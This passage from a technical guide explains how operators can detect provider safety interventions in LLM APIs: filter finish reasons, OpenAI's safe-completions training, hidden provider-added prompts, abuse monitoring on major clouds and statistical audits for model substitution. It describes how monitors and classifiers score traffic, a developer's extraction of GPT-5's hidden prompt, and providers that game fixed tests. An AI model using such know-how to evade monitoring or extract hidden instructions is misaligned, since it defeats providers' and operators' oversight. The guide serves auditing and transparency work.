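"usage": {"completion_tokens": 120, ...}
```

The prompt had passed in every category, but the filter had blocked the model's answer. Azure does not return a 400 status in that case, so Helicone was probably not at fault. The customer's software needed to check the finish reason as well as the status code.

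GitLab, which makes a software development platform, faced a related problem with code suggestions. Its *Log safety attributes from Vertex AI* explains that suggestions were empty when Google's safety policy blocked the output. It proposes logging Google's safety attributes so that GitLab could see how often this happened and whether its own changes to the text were responsible.

Dashboards that track only HTTP errors miss refusals returned with a status of 200. If a provider's classifier started refusing one request in 20 this way, the error rate would not change.

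Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, then setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. The gap is the number of refused requests that got no answer. If classifiers decline ten requests and fallback models answer six, the gap is four.

With server-side fallback, the operator has to use the `fallback` block to count refusals on requests that a fallback model then answered. Sticky routing also distorts the gap because it adds fallback answers without adding refusals. In the example above, 20 sticky-routed turns would change the gap from 4 to −16 and hide the four failures, so the operator should count those turns separately.

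### What OpenTelemetry can record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, and its conventions give common names to the details that monitoring tools store. A record of one operation, such as a call to a model, is a *span*, and each detail in it is an *attribute*. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no attribute for a filter result, a guardrail trace or a refusal category. Several attributes are still useful for detecting interventions:

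| Attribute | What the operator can use it for |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Finding blocks and refusals; it holds one value per answer |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Finding fallback or rerouting |
| `gen_ai.response.time_to_first_chunk` | Finding streams that started late |
| `gen_ai.response.id` | Matching the span to a saved response |

The accuracy of the finish reason in a span depends on the layer that recorded it. If a gateway has already changed `SPII` to `content_filter`, the span will contain `content_filter`.

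The conventions also include attributes for evaluations, with a name, a score, a label and an explanation. An operator could store a filter's category and severity there, but a monitoring tool might then display them as quality scores. Custom attributes are clearer:

```
gen_ai.request.model            claude-fable-5
gen_ai.response.model           claude-opus-4-8
gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  ["end_turn"]
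trainingapp.refusal.category    cyber
```

The last attribute is the operator's own. Without it, the span would show a change of model but not the reason.

A standard field for filter results may come later. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the format for model calls the status "Development", so the names could change. In May 2026, the developer eeee2345 closed a proposal for attributes beginning with `gen_ai.threat.detection` and moved the discussion to the separate repository that now holds these conventions. Those attributes would have covered a related subject, but not necessarily providers' filter results.

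### Handling a response

The following procedure works with any of the five providers:

1. Save the raw response and the request ID before any library or gateway converts them. Providers' support teams can use the ID to find the request. Restrict access to these records, because they can contain personal data.
2. Check the HTTP status for errors, then branch on the finish reason. Don't use empty text as the test for a block. Log any unrecognised value for review, without assuming that it means success or a safety block.
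3. If a filter stopped the answer partway, remove the partial text from the screen and the saved conversation. Keep it if a fallback model continued from it.
4. If a classifier refused the request, retry on a different model, since the same one will usually refuse again. Set the retry limit per request, because an agent can receive several refusals in one turn. Include the fallback settings in the code that handles retries and errors, too.
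5. Count errors, refusals and fallbacks separately, and keep the provider's original code with each one.
6. After upgrading a library or gateway, run a prompt that reliably triggers one of the operator's own filters. Check that the finish reason and the details of the block reach both the app and the monitoring tool, with streaming on and off.

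## Safety interventions that no response field reports

A complete log of raw responses contains only the signals that the provider sent. Providers also act in ways that leave every field looking normal, though many of these measures are public knowledge. It helps to separate three conditions:

- *Disclosed for each request*: the response, or a message tied to it, shows the intervention. Anthropic's refusal categories are an example.
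- *Disclosed only in documentation*: the provider has said that it may do something, but the operator can't tell whether it did so to a particular request. The silent Fable 5 safeguard was of this kind, because Anthropic had described it in the system card.
- *Not disclosed*: operators find out through tests, leaks or complaints, if at all.

Some interventions have a visible effect on the response but no stated reason. When OpenAI rerouted Codex traffic to another model, the response included that model's name but no reason for the change. By default, Imagen could return two of four requested images with no explanation for the missing ones.

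| Intervention | A documented case | Disclosure | Does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and softened answers from training | OpenAI's safe completions | Documentation only | Certainly |
| Text added to the prompt | A sentence that OpenAI added for GPT-4o mini | None, until a developer complained | Certainly for facts such as dates; probably for safety instructions, though perhaps not on APIs |
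| Monitoring after the reply | Abuse monitoring on Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud | Documentation, and sometimes a later email | Certainly, but an operator can't tell for a single request |
| Changed filters or thresholds | Anthropic's "enhanced safety filters" | Documentation only | Very likely; Anthropic says it may do this |

### Answers that the model softens itself

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes in detail how OpenAI trains models to give partial answers. It gives the example of two prompts that ask for the same technical values for igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. GPT-5 declined to provide the values in response to the engineering version, but offered safety standards and a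 checklist of questions for the supplier.

OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples with three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each:

```
reward = helpfulness × safety      (each between 0 and 1)
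```

Because OpenAI multiplies the two scores, a dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. With made-up scores, the security trainee's question about how malware spreads might work out like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with working attack code | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
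| Detailed answer close to the policy's limit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation without operational detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The general explanation wins, and it reaches the operator as ordinary text with an ordinary finish reason.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison better isolates the effect of that training, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. An automated grader rated GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on the others.

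OpenAI also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without telling them which model wrote which answer. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the automated grader rated how harmful the unsafe answers were.

| Measure | Trained to refuse | Trained for safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people rated safe, experimental pair | 87% | 90% |
| Answers people rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
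| Comparisons won on helpfulness, experimental pair | 30% | 53% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |
| Unsafe biology answers with moderate or high harm, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 42.7% | 14.7% |

The results are good evidence that safe completions help users more than flat refusals do. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but the human ratings agree with the automated ones, and the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

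They are weaker evidence that an operator gets everything it asked for. On the automated grader's four-point helpfulness scale, an answer that only partly addresses the request can score three. The trainee might get such an answer and not realise that it omits the step the lesson depends on.

Sometimes a partial answer mentions what it leaves out. GPT-5 began its firework answer by listing what it would not provide, and OpenAI's reward favours transparent refusals. But the main results cover safety and helpfulness, not how often partial answers mention their omissions. An operator can instruct the model to add a line whenever it withholds detail. That line would be useful when it appears, but an answer without it could still be incomplete.

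A provider could also soften answers without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a research method for steering a model while it answers, so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. The paper shows that such softening is possible, but not that any provider does it.

### Text that the provider adds to the prompt

The clearest admission of added text concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company had added a sentence to the system message to reduce the model's mistakes about recent events. The sentence gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it knows little. The reply described such changes as rare and acknowledged that OpenAI should have documented this one.

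The sentence was not a safety measure, but the case proves that a provider can change an API prompt without telling the operator.

OpenAI seems to have continued the practice with GPT-5. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked the model for the date through the API and got the right answer. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", he got the right date in French. A model can't learn today's date in training, so something must have supplied it, and his prompt had not replaced it.

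The full wording of the hidden prompt is less certain. Another developer got GPT-5 to output what appeared to be the prompt, including a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not extract the text himself, but when he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, its output gave a value of about 3.

Two later reports from developers are also unconfirmed:

- *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quotes an alleged hidden prompt for GPT-5.2. It repeats the oververbosity setting and adds instructions on tone, formatting and emojis. The thread's complaint is that the added date interferes with tests, presumably because the prompt is then different every day.
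- *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* describes GPT-5.4 citing a hidden prompt with a cutoff of June 2024 and declining to state later facts reliably. Another developer in the thread got news from as late as June 2025 without a web search.

Models can invent details about their own instructions, so neither text is reliable word for word. But if the GPT-5.4 report is right, an operator could mistake a refusal caused by a wrong date in a hidden prompt for caution the model learned in training.

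Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method called *response steering*. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to change how Claude responds.

The trainee's malware question is the kind that could trigger it by mistake. The response fields would probably look the same as for any other finished answer, as with the silent Fable 5 safeguard.

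Anthropic does not explain whether it uses response steering on the API as well as in its own apps, or whether it tells API customers about it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's usage policy as allowing the company to "block or modify model outputs" when inputs violate the policy. Anthropic has therefore very likely used response steering somewhere, but it is unclear whether this affects an operator's requests today.

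### Monitoring after the reply

Abuse monitoring usually starts with automated classifiers. On Azure, Microsoft scores customers on how often their traffic contains harmful content, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. Microsoft may sample the flagged prompts and answers for review. An AI model reviews them by default, and Microsoft employees may review them if the model's confidence is too low.

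AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describe the different combinations of storage and review that the two companies rely on. The AWS and Google columns reflect their documentation in November 2026.

| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may keep | Flagged text, for human review | Up to 30 days: flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days for most Google models; all traffic for up to 30 days for "Advanced AI" such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra |
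| Who may read it | Microsoft employees, if automated review is not enough | AWS, for flagged Fable traffic | Authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts |
| When the customer hears | By email, once Microsoft has confirmed abuse | By email, if AWS wants information about a potential violation | If Google wants clarification after looking at flagged prompts |

Microsoft therefore first contacts a customer to report a finding, while AWS or Google may first write to ask a question. None of the three describes notifying customers whose flagged prompts turn out to be harmless. If a reviewer reads the trainee's malware question and clears it, the training company will probably never learn that the question was flagged.

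Logging and human review also depend on the customer's contract. By default, customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from prompt logging for most of Google's own models. Microsoft lets some customers apply to turn off storage and human review, but it may still run automated reviews and limit their access if it detects severe or repeated abuse.

These rules can change within months. In June 2026, AWS described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or answers. The November version, from the documentation for AWS's European cloud, allows both human review and storage for some models. Part of the difference could be regional, but an operator that promised its customers "no human review" in June should check whether that is still true.

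Google Cloud's August documentation offered a form for opting out of prompt logging on its standard models, but the November version does not. The November version also states that both Google and the model providers run automated tools on logged "Advanced AI" traffic. AWS, by contrast, says it does not share retained Bedrock traffic with the models' makers.

A few signals exist outside the API response. If Microsoft has turned off storage for an approved customer, the customer's Azure settings contain:

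```
{"name": "ContentLogging", "value": "false"}
```

If storage is on, the entry is missing. Microsoft offers a dashboard that gives each end user an abuse score between 0 and 1, so the operator may be able to act before Microsoft does. Google Cloud now puts abuse notices in its customers' logs as well as emailing them, though these notices may not cover AI use. These scores and notices describe a user or an account, and the operator cannot tell from them whether anyone reviewed a particular answer.

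### When the same request gets a different result

An operator can send the same request twice and have only the second one blocked. The second response may include a finish reason and a category for the block without showing what change caused it.

One possible cause is the account's history. Anthropic may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters", which make its detection models more sensitive, to users who repeatedly violate its policies. A question that passed the filters once could therefore fail them later because of what the same user asked in between.

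Another cause is the customer's access level. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for companies in the Cyber Verification Program according to their tier. The tier for defensive work covers malware analysis, and a separate tier for red teams covers authorised penetration testing. The trainee's question might be answered on one company's account and refused on another's. Anthropic describes the tiers publicly, so a company that knows its own tier can at least allow for this difference.

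The provider can also retrain or adjust a classifier. In its help page on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic asks customers to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can make the filters more accurate. This implies that it updates the filters without changing the model's name. Such an update probably explains why Fable 5 stopped passing the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model in June 2026. Google, by contrast, keeps its configurable filters unchanged for each released model version.

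Default settings can also change. Google apparently turned its configurable filters off by default between one generation of Gemini models and the next. An operator who relied on the old default would have found no notice of the change in the response, but could have seen that the safety ratings had disappeared.

Bedrock's trace can include a guardrail's version number, which makes such changes easier to track. The refusal fields for Anthropic's own classifiers have no equivalent, so an operator can't tell whether two refusals came from the same version of the classifier.

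### Looking for changes from outside

The most practical test is to send the same prompts regularly and compare the results. The training company could write 200 harmless security questions and send them every day to the same dated model version, with the same settings. Suppose the model usually refuses 4 of them and one day refuses 16. A gap that large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 100 comparisons, so the company would have good reason to investigate.

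To detect softened answers, the company can instead list the technical points a good answer to each question should contain and count how many are missing. If answers that used to cover five points now cover three, something has probably changed, but the company cannot tell from the count whether the cause is a filter, added text or a model update.

Test prompts that look like attacks may count against the company's account and lead to stricter filtering, which would create the change the company was looking for. A dishonest provider could also recognise fixed tests and treat them better than ordinary traffic. Mixing in new prompts makes the tests harder to recognise.

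Response times give weaker evidence. An extra check might add 100 milliseconds, but an operator's ordinary response times could easily have a standard deviation of 500 milliseconds. The operator would then need roughly 400 requests from before the check was added and 400 from after for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a clear slowdown could come from a slower server rather than a safety check.

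Token counts can sometimes reveal added text. In an Anthropic example, the system prompt "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude" total 14 input tokens. If the same request later counted as 60 tokens, added text could account for the extra 46.

A token count can also rise for reasons other than a safety intervention. According to Anthropic's *Token counting* as of May 2026, the counts are estimates and may include tokens that Anthropic adds automatically for "system optimizations" and does not bill for. A new model can also divide text into tokens differently. For example, Anthropic's Fable models count roughly 30% more tokens for the same prompt than models before Claude Opus 4.7. A steady count doesn't rule out an intervention, because a provider could leave its added text out of the total.

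### Statistical tests

Researchers have developed more formal ways to check an API, mainly to catch companies that advertise one model and serve another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) uses a *two-sample test*, which compares the API's answers with a trusted reference's answers to the same prompts and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Gao and colleagues also published a dataset of 1 million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions.

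Such a test first measures how different the two sets of answers are. One common method then pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences from the random splits, the tester concludes that the sources differ. The result does not show whether any particular answer was altered.

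Later work considered providers that try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares several detection methods, from asking a model its name to checking the probabilities of its words. The scenarios include providers that swap the model for only some requests or behave differently on benchmarks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also covers partial substitution, which makes the API's answers a mixture:

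```
answers = (1 − q) × advertised model + q × other model
```

When *q*, the share of substituted answers, is small, the mixture looks much like the advertised model. The same work lists "prompt injection", presumably meaning text that the provider adds to the prompt, among the deviations a test could detect. Tests designed to detect swapped models may therefore also reveal some silent safety measures.

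That work's test needs a reference model that the tester can fully access. This is possible for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) instead used the official API as the reference for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It tested three services on four benchmarks, using eight model configurations in all. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on mathematics and science questions.

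The study used a significance level of 0.05, so an honest service should fail about one test in 20. An operator who tested each of eight configurations on four benchmarks this way should expect 1.6 false alarms in the 32 tests. The chance of at least one would be about 81% if the tests were independent. *Real Money, Fake Models* also cautions that a pass applies only to the prompts in the test.

Honest providers can also differ from one another, since there are many legitimate ways to run the same model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. It scores the API's answers locally and checks whether too many of them are ones the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The test met its standard for false alarms on all 26 of the plain, honest services in the study. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a provider that swapped the model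 on 10% of requests, which cost cents and took a few minutes of computing.

That is cheap enough for regular use, but the experiments covered only two model families. They also do not give an operator who suspects the official provider of a closed model a trusted set of answers to compare against. The operator's best reference may be its own saved answers from before the suspected change, or answers from another account. If both accounts get the same altered answers, comparing them will not reveal the alteration.

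### How many requests would it take?

Anthropic estimated that the original Fable 5 safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. If it had affected requests at random, an operator would need almost 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of meeting it once:

```
chance of meeting it in n requests = 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n
n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985
```

After 1,000 requests, the chance is only about 26%. The prompts also have to vary, because a classifier will probably make the same decision each time it scores the same prompt.

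An operator who receives an altered answer may not recognise it. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that critics objected to the safeguard partly because an altered answer could look like an ordinary model failure. Suppose 1% of Fable 5's normal answers are strangely poor. Among 10,000 requests, the operator would receive about 100 poor answers with ordinary causes and 3 that the safeguard had weakened. Each of these poor answers would have only about a 3% chance of having been weakened by the safeguard.

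Statistical tests have trouble with such a low rate too. If Mei and colleagues' "few hundred" means 300 requests, a 10% substitution rate produces 30 substituted answers. At 0.03%, it would take 100,000 requests to produce 30. The test could need many more than that, because random variation also grows with the number of requests. For a test that compares averages, the number of requests needed grows with the square of the drop in rate, so a rate 333 times lower would raise the requirement from 300 requests to about 33 million.

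But the safeguard did not act at random. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and for those organisations the numbers are very different:

| Where the affected requests are | Share of the operator's requests affected | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all customers | 0.03% | 9,985 |
| In 0.1% of organisations, each sending 10 times the average traffic | 3% | 99 |
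| In 0.1% of organisations, each sending average traffic | 30% | 9 |
| In other organisations only | 0% | No number is enough |

A company that trains language models could therefore have encountered the safeguard on its first day using Fable 5, while the security-training company might never have done so. An outside auditor would need to sample about 3,000 organisations at random to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

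An auditor is more likely to detect a safeguard triggered by a prompt's subject if they send prompts on that subject. This would not work if the provider selected accounts instead. Forethought considers it possible in theory for a company to alter answers for only one group or person. The auditor would then receive unaltered answers, and only the targets would have any evidence to examine.
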